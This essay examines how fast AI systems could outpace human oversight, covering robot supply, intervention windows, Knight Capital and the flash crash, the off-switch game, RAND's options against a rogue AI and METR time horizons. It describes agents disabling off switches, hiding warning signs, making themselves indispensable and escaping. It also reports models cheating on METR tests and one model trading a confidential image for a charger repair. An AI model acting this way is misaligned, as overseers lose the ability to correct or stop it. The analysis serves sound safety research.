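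Humanoid robots are much rarer. Manufacturers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Nobody knows the exact number. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

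Few of these machines do essential work. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and helping shoppers. About 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%) combined.

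### Why fast planning doesn't make matter move faster

Suppose a machine has to move a load over a distance *d*, starting and ending at rest, and its motors can speed the load up or slow it down at a rate *a*. The shortest possible time is

*t* = 2√(*d*/*a*)

A machine that can accelerate and brake at 5 metres per second squared needs at least about 0.9 seconds to move one metre and stop. Halving that time takes four times the acceleration, and so four times the force. A better planner can find a shorter route or avoid wasted movements, but it can't make the machine cover a given distance faster than its acceleration allows.

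Robots run by large language models still work far below the speed their hardware allows, because they spend so much time waiting for the model. If a job takes four hours and the arm moves for only 20 minutes, instant planning would make the job 12 times as fast. Faster planning couldn't shorten the remaining 20 minutes, which the arm needs to move. The robot would also still have to recharge and depend on someone to replace broken joints.

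The same problem affects laboratories where an AI system chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. If each experiment requires growing cells for a day, 30 experiments that each depend on the last will take a month, however quickly the system chooses them.

Physical delays offer less protection when a fast planner can direct many machines at the same time. A harmful plan that needs a thousand hours of physical work might take an hour if a thousand machines can share it. Physical delays also slow repairs, while a plan that only has to break things can be fast. Software can open a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, but a power company may wait many months for a new transformer.

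### From five million robots to a billion

Slow manufacture matters most for plans in which an AI system replaces human labour with its own machines. If the number of robots grows from *N*₀ to *N* and doubles every *T* years, the time this takes is

*t* = *T* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀)

An increase from 5 million to 1 billion is 200-fold, or about 7.6 doublings. That would take 7.6 years if the number doubled every year, 23 months if it doubled every three months, and about 61 years at 2025's growth rate of 9%.

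Either of the faster rates would require industry to expand enormously. To double the stock in the first year, factories would have to make 5 million robots, about eight times the number installed in 2025. To double it in the first three months, they would have to make robots at more than 30 times the 2025 installation rate. By the last three-month doubling, they would be making 500 million robots in a quarter, over 3,000 times the 2025 rate. Mines, chip factories and power stations would have to expand too. By comparison, the IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

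Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster than shipments of industrial robots. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, doubling about every six months. But they started from a very small base, and companies can buy most of the parts from existing industries. Once robots used a large share of the world's motors and batteries, those industries would have to grow too.

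This growth could speed up if robots did most of the work of building robots, or if governments gave it priority. A doubling time of one year seems possible only after such a change. Three months seems much less likely, because the new factories and mines would have to be built in that time.

### Dependence on human industry

AI systems also need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, and people help provide all of these. A system that is trying to keep running therefore has a reason not to harm the people who maintain it.

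AI systems depend on people to keep them running, which is a strong restraint against the most extreme plans. A system that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply, because the few tens of thousands of humanoid robots that exist, most of them used for entertainment or research, couldn't run the power stations. Killing everyone would therefore be a very bad plan for any system that has to keep running afterwards, at least until robots can do much more.

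AI's dependence on human labour is a weaker argument against the risk of losing control in general, because a system can need people's work without leaving them in charge. Power-station workers have kept supplying electricity under governments they would not have chosen. They also don't know which programs run in the data centres they supply, so they could easily support a misaligned system without realising it.

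A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, but one without new chips may run for years. If 5% of its working chips failed each year, about 60% of the original chips would still work after ten years. An AI system with a secure power supply might therefore have years to find a substitute for the chip industry.

Finally, depending on people for chips and maintenance restrains a system only if its objective extends far enough into the future for that support to matter. The agents that cheat on tests are trying to finish a single task, which next year's chip supply doesn't affect. A need for maintenance could even put a system under pressure. Sharrock and colleagues made a robot's battery run low, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture,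 though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

### Machines that are already connected

An AI system without its own robots can hire people, as Andon Labs' store manager did, or use other people's networked machinery. Cars, factories and waterworks have many motors and valves that respond to software. According to Williams, people have got Astra to drive a car around a parking lot.

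*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an AI system could come to control critical infrastructure. People might deliberately put a highly capable model in charge of a power grid, a financial system or nuclear command, and later lose control of it. Or the system might spread into such infrastructure by itself to pursue instrumental goals.

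Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that treats a system as a loop. A controller sends commands to actuators, such as switches and valves, and sensors report the result. A power grid already has actuators, so an AI system that became its controller would be able to act on the physical world without any robots. Barrett and colleagues stress that such a system can cause harm even when every component does what its designers intended, because the danger may come from how the components interact.

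In December 2015, human hackers remotely took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The attackers needed months of preparation, partly to learn how each company's systems worked. A fast AI system would have a large advantage in this kind of work, as Project Fetch suggests on a small scale. But much industrial equipment is old, poorly documented or not connected to any network, and some of it has mechanical safeguards that no software can override.

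For the next few years, existing infrastructure therefore looks like a more serious physical resource for an AI system than robots. People already depend on it, and utilities have commercial reasons to automate more of it. The Ukrainian distributors recovered quickly because they still had manual breakers and staff who knew how to use them. A utility that gave up both to save money would find it much harder to recover.

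## How much time people have to notice and stop a fast system

The Ukrainian power companies recovered because their staff could close the breakers again. When nobody can undo the damage, people have to stop a harmful plan before it gets that far. The time they have is the intervention window, which runs from the first detectable sign of a harmful course of action to the point at which it can no longer be reversed. People keep control if

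*N* + *D* + *S* < *W*

where *N* is the time they take to notice the sign, *D* the time they take to decide what to do, *S* the time it takes to stop the system, and *W* the intervention window.

Suppose an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice, and the bank can recall the payment within 24 hours. If the company's accountant notices the fraud after six hours, a manager takes three hours to decide what to do, and the bank needs two to act, the total is 11 hours and the company gets its money back. If the agent pays on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, it is too late to recall the payment. A faster recall procedure wouldn't have helped, because it would have saved at most two hours.

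Chin and colleagues write that sensing can fail because indicators lag behind events, decisions can fail because of paralysis, and interventions can fail because actions are badly timed or badly placed.

The length of a plan is a poor guide to how much time people will have to notice and stop it, because the visible steps may come last. An agent could spend weeks reading documents it has permission to read and then delete everything in a minute.

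### Four kinds of speed

People who call AI systems "fast" may mean that they think quickly, that they act quickly, that many copies work at once, or that new systems arrive quickly. Each kind of speed has a different effect on how much time people have to intervene.

Current models already write faster than people can read. In OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof, about 10,000 agents each wrote an average of roughly 41 tokens (about 30 English words) a second. An adult reads about four words a second. One agent therefore wrote nearly eight times as fast as a person could read, and keeping up with all of them would have taken about 77,000 people reading without a break. Supervisors need to read only some of this text, but they have to know which parts.

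As with robots, fast thinking shortens a plan only where the plan is waiting for thought. If a plan needs *H* days of thinking at human speed and *F* days of waiting for other things, a system that thinks *k* times as fast needs

*T* = *F* + *H*/*k*

days. With 80 days of thinking and 20 of waiting for banks and deliveries, a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person finishes in 21.6 days instead of 100. But if all the waiting is for software that responds within seconds, *F* almost disappears.

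How fast a system can act depends on what it is connected to. A command can delete a database in a moment, while an international bank transfer can take days. The speed of the last step before the damage becomes permanent matters most, because a slow last step gives people time to intervene even if the earlier steps were fast.

Running many copies of an AI system uses up supervisors' attention. If 1,000 agents each ask for one decision a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to make it properly, supervising them takes 500 people. Copies can also finish a harmful task sooner by dividing it up.

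The arrival of new systems reduces the time people have to learn from an incident, though it hardly changes the time they have to notice and stop one. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's worry that there may be little time between the first serious warning signs and the development of highly capable agents that understand their situation. Researchers and policymakers would then have little chance to take the warnings into account. If a regulator needs 18 months to write a rule and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the rule will be three generations out of date when it takes effect.

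### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software has acted faster than people in financial markets for decades, and regulators have investigated the failures in detail. One of the worst happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

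Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this program on. The old program was meant to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the program.

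When the market opened at 9.30, the server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

The first detectable sign was a set of 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight staff from 8.01, with an error message naming the old program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The company had 89 minutes before the market opened to prevent the whole loss.

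Once trading began, senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in an internal account, but they couldn't tell where it came from. They relied on a monitoring screen that didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

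Knight's staff took much longer to decide what to do than to notice the problem, because they tried to diagnose the fault before disconnecting the system. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such incidents and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

Each trade was final almost immediately, so Knight's loss grew with every minute of delay, but stopping the system at any point would still have limited it. If the loss grew evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the system after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

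An automatic stop could have been far quicker. The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop at the limit would have taken effect within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so the stop might sometimes have interrupted ordinary business.

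### The five-second pause

An automatic stop operated during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official timeline. Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, while demand from buyers dwindled. At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

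The software was checking for a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which many investors leave in place to sell automatically once the price falls far enough. Each sale can push the price down and trigger the next. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the pause prevents these orders from driving the price beyond a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the five seconds, but no trades went through. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, from about 1,056 to 1,097.

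A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out why a market is crashing. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the official findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The pause still seems to have helped because it gave buyers time to return, even though the original cause, the fund manager's program, went on selling until 2.51.

This is only one event, and the price might have recovered without a pause. But regulators found pauses convincing enough to extend them to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Futures exchanges still use automatic pauses, and Interactive Brokers describes several on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about tariffs. The market was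 reacting to real news that day, so a pause can also interrupt a market that is working as it should.

### Why only some of the damage was reversible

Most of the price falls in the flash crash were easy to reverse because nothing had happened to the companies themselves, and prices recovered once buyers returned. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price.

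Exchanges cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved the most. The other trades stood as legitimate purchases and sales by other people. Knight's losses pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Both events involved software that traded far faster than people could follow. Whether anyone could undo a trade depended mostly on rules and on who was on the other side of it. The same is true of undoing an AI agent's actions. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. But a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final, and nobody can make people forget a secret that an agent has published. If an agent copies a model's weights to a stranger's computer, the copy remains there after the original is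 switched off.

The trading programs were also much easier to stop than a capable misaligned agent might be, because neither did anything to avoid being stopped. An agent that searches for plans might disable its off switch or hide the signs that would lead someone to use it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot has three choices:

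- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it, for a result worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, for a result worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game in which a robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but nature draws the human's utility, *U*, at random and reveals it only to the human.

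Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits for an informed human, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting. The robot has no reason to resist being switched off, because a human who presses the switch shows that the action was harmful.

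Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)}

In the example, Δ is 4, the smaller of 8 and 4. If the robot is certain that the action is good, Δ falls to zero, and any chance that the human is mistaken gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch.

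The model leaves out the loss from waiting, which matters a great deal for a fast system. Suppose, in an example that isn't in the original paper, that waiting reduces the payoff by *c* whatever the human decides. Waiting is then worth 8 − *c*, so the robot has no reason to defer if *c* is more than 4. If each minute of waiting subtracts 0.1, the robot should wait for a person who answers in ten minutes but not for one who takes an hour. A system that could do more useful work in that hour has a stronger reason not to wait.

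Human mistakes weaken the incentive too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of a fallible human, the probability of allowing the action is

1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a more error-prone human. With *β* = 20, the human in the example would allow the good action only 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting.

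Real approval habits may not be much better. Claude Code users approved 97% of ordinary permission prompts, and testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. If a human approved good and bad actions at those rates, waiting would be worth about 4.3 in the example, and any delay that reduced that value by more than 0.3 would make waiting pointless. Companies can't easily solve this by asking people to decide faster, because hurried people make more mistakes.

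### Objections to the game

The most serious objection to the off-switch game is that it assumes the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and that the robot is merely unsure what that is. A misaligned agent may not have that goal. If its objective is to pass a test, a person reaching for the off switch is only an obstacle. The game shows how to keep a roughly aligned system correctable, but not how to produce one.

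Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their game has only one decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. A robot that is more unsure than the evidence warrants is also easier to correct but less useful. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so it could be large for agents that can write any email or program.

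An agent that would obey any shutdown order can also make sure that nobody gives one. *Human Control* (2023) points out that it could make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do serious harm. A careful human would then have no reason to switch it off. A hospital would be in this position if only its agent could interpret its records.

Finally, the theorem applies to an agent that calculates expected values from explicit beliefs about what people want, and nobody trains language models in quite this way. A language model may learn to defer to people, but researchers have to test whether it does, because the theorem can't establish this for language models.

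### Ways to buy time, and what they cost

People can notice and stop a fast system in time by reacting faster or by giving themselves more time to react. Most practical remedies do one or the other, and all of them give up some of the speed that made the system attractive.

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can lose before anyone reacts. If an agent can spend at most *L* dollars an hour and people need *R* hours to notice, decide and stop it, the loss is at most *L* × *R*. A company that needs three hours and can afford to lose $15,000 should set the limit at $5,000 an hour. Rate limits on emails, deletions or new accounts work the same way. But all these limits have to apply to the company's agents combined. If it runs 1,000 agents and gives each one a $5,000 hourly limit, it could lose $15 million in three hours. Knight Capital made a similar mistake by setting position limits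 for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

These limits also delay urgent legitimate work, and they do little to prevent harm that takes a single action, such as leaking a secret by email.

Narrow permissions can give people more time to notice and stop an agent. An agent that has to obtain new access before it can do harm will usually leave signs of trying, such as failed logins or a request for an administrator's role. But narrow permissions also make agents stop more often to ask for access they need for ordinary work, and people who tire of the requests may grant too much.

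Delaying irreversible acts probably gives the most protection for the least lost speed. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents as irreversible, so holding those for a day would leave more than 99% of actions at full speed. Better still, a company can make many irreversible acts reversible. If its storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, *W* goes from almost nothing to a month without anyone having to react faster.

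Someone has to label irreversible actions correctly, which is hard because a plan can be irreversible even if each of its steps looks harmless. An agent might move a confidential file to a shared folder one day and open the folder to the public a week later. Some irreversible actions are also too urgent to delay. A system that defends a network can't wait a day before cutting off an attacker.

Automatic stops react fastest but create false alarms. Suppose 10 in every million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. For every million actions, it will raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Checking each alarm for five minutes would take staff about 84 hours. If every alarm stops the system, the system may be useless.

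A stop has to leave things in a safe state. Pausing a market for five seconds does little harm, but pausing the controller of a power grid could cause a blackout. An agent that knows the threshold for triggering a stop can stay just below it. Knight Capital had a control that kept the price of some orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it couldn't block mistaken orders while the market price moved by less than that. It also didn't apply to the 212 orders that led to the firm's loss.

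Rehearsed incident response mainly reduces *D*, by settling in advance who can disconnect a system, on what evidence, and without whose approval. People will sometimes switch off valuable systems needlessly, and their employer has to accept this, or they will hesitate when a shutdown is needed. An organisation also has to learn from its near misses. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the real market. It fixed that fault but didn't review its controls more broadly.

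Governments would have to prepare too. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger safety cultures and systems that are secure by design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels borrowed from intelligence agencies. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research, level 3 covers consistent patterns in several real incidents, and at level 5 people's attempts to correct the system no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give officials time to respond as the level rises, but the scale would be of little use if a system could go from level 2 to level 5 over a weekend.

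All these measures depend on a person or a system noticing the first sign. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities. Her main example is the escapes of summer 2026, some of which took a while to discover.

### Stopping a system that has already spread

If people fail to stop a system in time at a single company or data centre, they may still be able to stop it nationally or globally. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic ways to do this. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and it considers only measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

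One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse from one explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, since a metal-clad building without windows cuts the strength of the field to about a tenth. The pulse could do more damage to power grids, which people would need in order to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

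Another option is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This would make it harder for the AI system to spread and coordinate. But a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and it would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative routes. The last option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people might lose control of those programs too.

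Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. That is convincing for the study's scenario, but the scenario is extreme. It includes an AI system that can survive without human maintainers, which today's robots couldn't make possible. Vermeer also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be the obvious place to start against a system that still depended on a few large ones.

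Before officials could stop a fast AI system, they would have to recognise that one was acting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack. They needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack until the second round, set about a week later. The organisers chose that delay, so it doesn't measure how long attribution would take. But if the agents kept copying themselves and their number doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

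### Whether slow people can control a much faster system

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks that no set of remedies would be enough for a superintelligence. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control by five abilities. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons why they would lack this control:

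1. Control sets people against an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, so they will lose whatever restrictions they start with.
2. Even if the system is perfectly aligned, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought makes control impossible or meaningless.
3. Competition and commercial pressure push people to delegate more, and AI systems may spread on their own, so the safeguards that people need will erode.

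Aguirre illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time fifty times more slowly than the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calls the analogy quite persuasive in *Import AI 435* (2025). He describes how well-meaning staff would find ways around their absent boss because the company couldn't function if every decision had to wait, so the chief executive could lose control without anyone rebelling.

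The analogy explains well how delegation grows, and it fits the off-switch example, in which waiting stops being worthwhile once the delay does too much harm. But the factor of 50 is an assumption, and it applies to the whole company. A real company that thought 50 times as fast would still have to wait for customers, courts and building work. The chief executive could also ask the bank to require a signature for any payment above a certain size. That would slow the company down, but people would still make the largest decisions.

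Defenders can also work at machine speed. The software that paused the futures market didn't need a person to notice the crash. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious version of this defence from RAND, which is optimistic about protecting US infrastructure against attacks by a future superintelligence. If this worked, it would also protect people from a criminal, a hostile state or a company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. It would be hard because defenders would have to secure a vast number of systems, many of them old, while an attacker might need only one way in. And if the defence relied on AI systems as capable as the attacker, people would have to trust those systems too.

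Slow institutions delay defenders more than they delay an AI system, which can avoid many of them by choosing a plan that needs no court, bank or shipping company. Defenders often need legal authority to seize servers and agreement from other governments to act abroad. This is a reason to make those legal and diplomatic decisions beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, including improvements to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

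Aguirre's first reason is convincing only if the system is misaligned, since an opponent has to want something different from what people want. The second is the most original, but it sets a very high standard. People have some control over the medicines they use and the governments they elect without fully understanding either. An aligned system might explain the important choices slowly enough for people to make them, but people would have to rely on its judgement about which choices were important.

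Today's evidence best supports the third reason. Claude Code users already skip permission checks in a quarter of interactive sessions, where a check delays them by a few seconds. A company whose agents did a week's work in an hour would lose almost six months of work by waiting a day for human approval. Aguirre accepts that there might be a technical way to control superintelligence, using formally verified systems whose abilities developers expand very gradually, but thinks it would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

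## How far current systems work without human help

Each time an AI system gets stuck and needs human help, people have a chance to see what it is doing. A system that can work alone for longer gives them fewer of these chances and can finish longer plans. Most measurements of this ability come from test tasks or ordinary work inside AI companies, where nobody is trying to stop the system.

### How METR measures a time horizon

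METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert takes to do each one. For some tasks, it times people who complete them.
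2. The model attempts the same tasks as an agent, using tools.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to the model's successes and failures. The curve gives a probability of success for each length of task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a task takes a person a time *t*, and the model's time horizon is *h*, the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

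where a larger *β* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer.

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 63 minutes for the 80% horizon. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would complete 90% of tasks that take about 14 minutes and 23% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

So a model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. With five independent tries at a 23% chance each, a system would succeed at least once 73% of the time. But if an agent has only one chance to disable a monitor without getting caught, its 80% or 90% horizon matters more for that step.

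A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the model runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do some work that takes a person ten hours, and it may finish in much less time.

### METR's results in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. At the faster rate, 27 hours would grow to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months. At the slower rate, it would take about three and a half years.

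On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

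One reason is probably that developers can easily reward a model in training when software can check its answer, but it's harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Models are nevertheless improving on tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

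These weaknesses matter as much to the argument from speed as the 27 hours do. An agent trying to avoid shutdown would have to judge what its overseers might notice and how they would react. Also, nobody tries to stop the agent in METR's tasks, as a company would if it noticed an intruder.

### How far to trust the numbers

Many of the human times behind the graph are estimates. In a January update to its tasks, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

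In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable. METR's calculation leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

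An error of that size could turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. It would make little difference to a forecast for 2030, since models improve by a factor of 2.3 in about four months at the current rate, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether it can leave a particular model alone for a day. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, that could distort the doubling time too.

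Another problem is that doubling the time a task takes a person may not always make it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

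This would have exaggerated progress while the leading models passed through that range, from roughly 2023 to early 2025. It doesn't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs above 30 minutes.

A set of tasks also can't measure abilities far beyond its hardest problems. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the exact number literally.

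In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November figure is close to her original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks and may not be comparable.

METR accepts most of these criticisms. It agrees that its intervals are wide and that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and it has responded mainly by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. The January update reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

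METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

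The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test environment. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it never solved. Counting them as failures may make the figure too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks as intended if it had not found a shortcut. Neither choice is right for judging loss of control, because an escaping agent would need the ability to find and exploit such flaws.

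### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that tests favour neat tasks that software can mark, while real work is much messier. He compares horizons based on benchmark scores with horizons based on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

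Naam's method gives the best models available on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, and METR didn't measure it. METR's own November result was up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Part of the gap is therefore between METR's results and other people's extrapolations from them.

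A large gap remains even without Naam's reconstruction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up with the same main title (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

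OpenAI's agents completed just under half of its tasks of around three hours, while METR's best result was half of tasks of 27 hours. The two figures may come from different models, and some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. Researchers also tend to try harder tasks as agents improve, which holds the success rate down. But much of the difference is probably because real work involves vague instructions and new code that has to fit in with a lot of old code.

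The results also varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding, which means writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. If an agent with this record attempted sabotage, it might monitor a long process very well but fail at engineering that its plan depended on.

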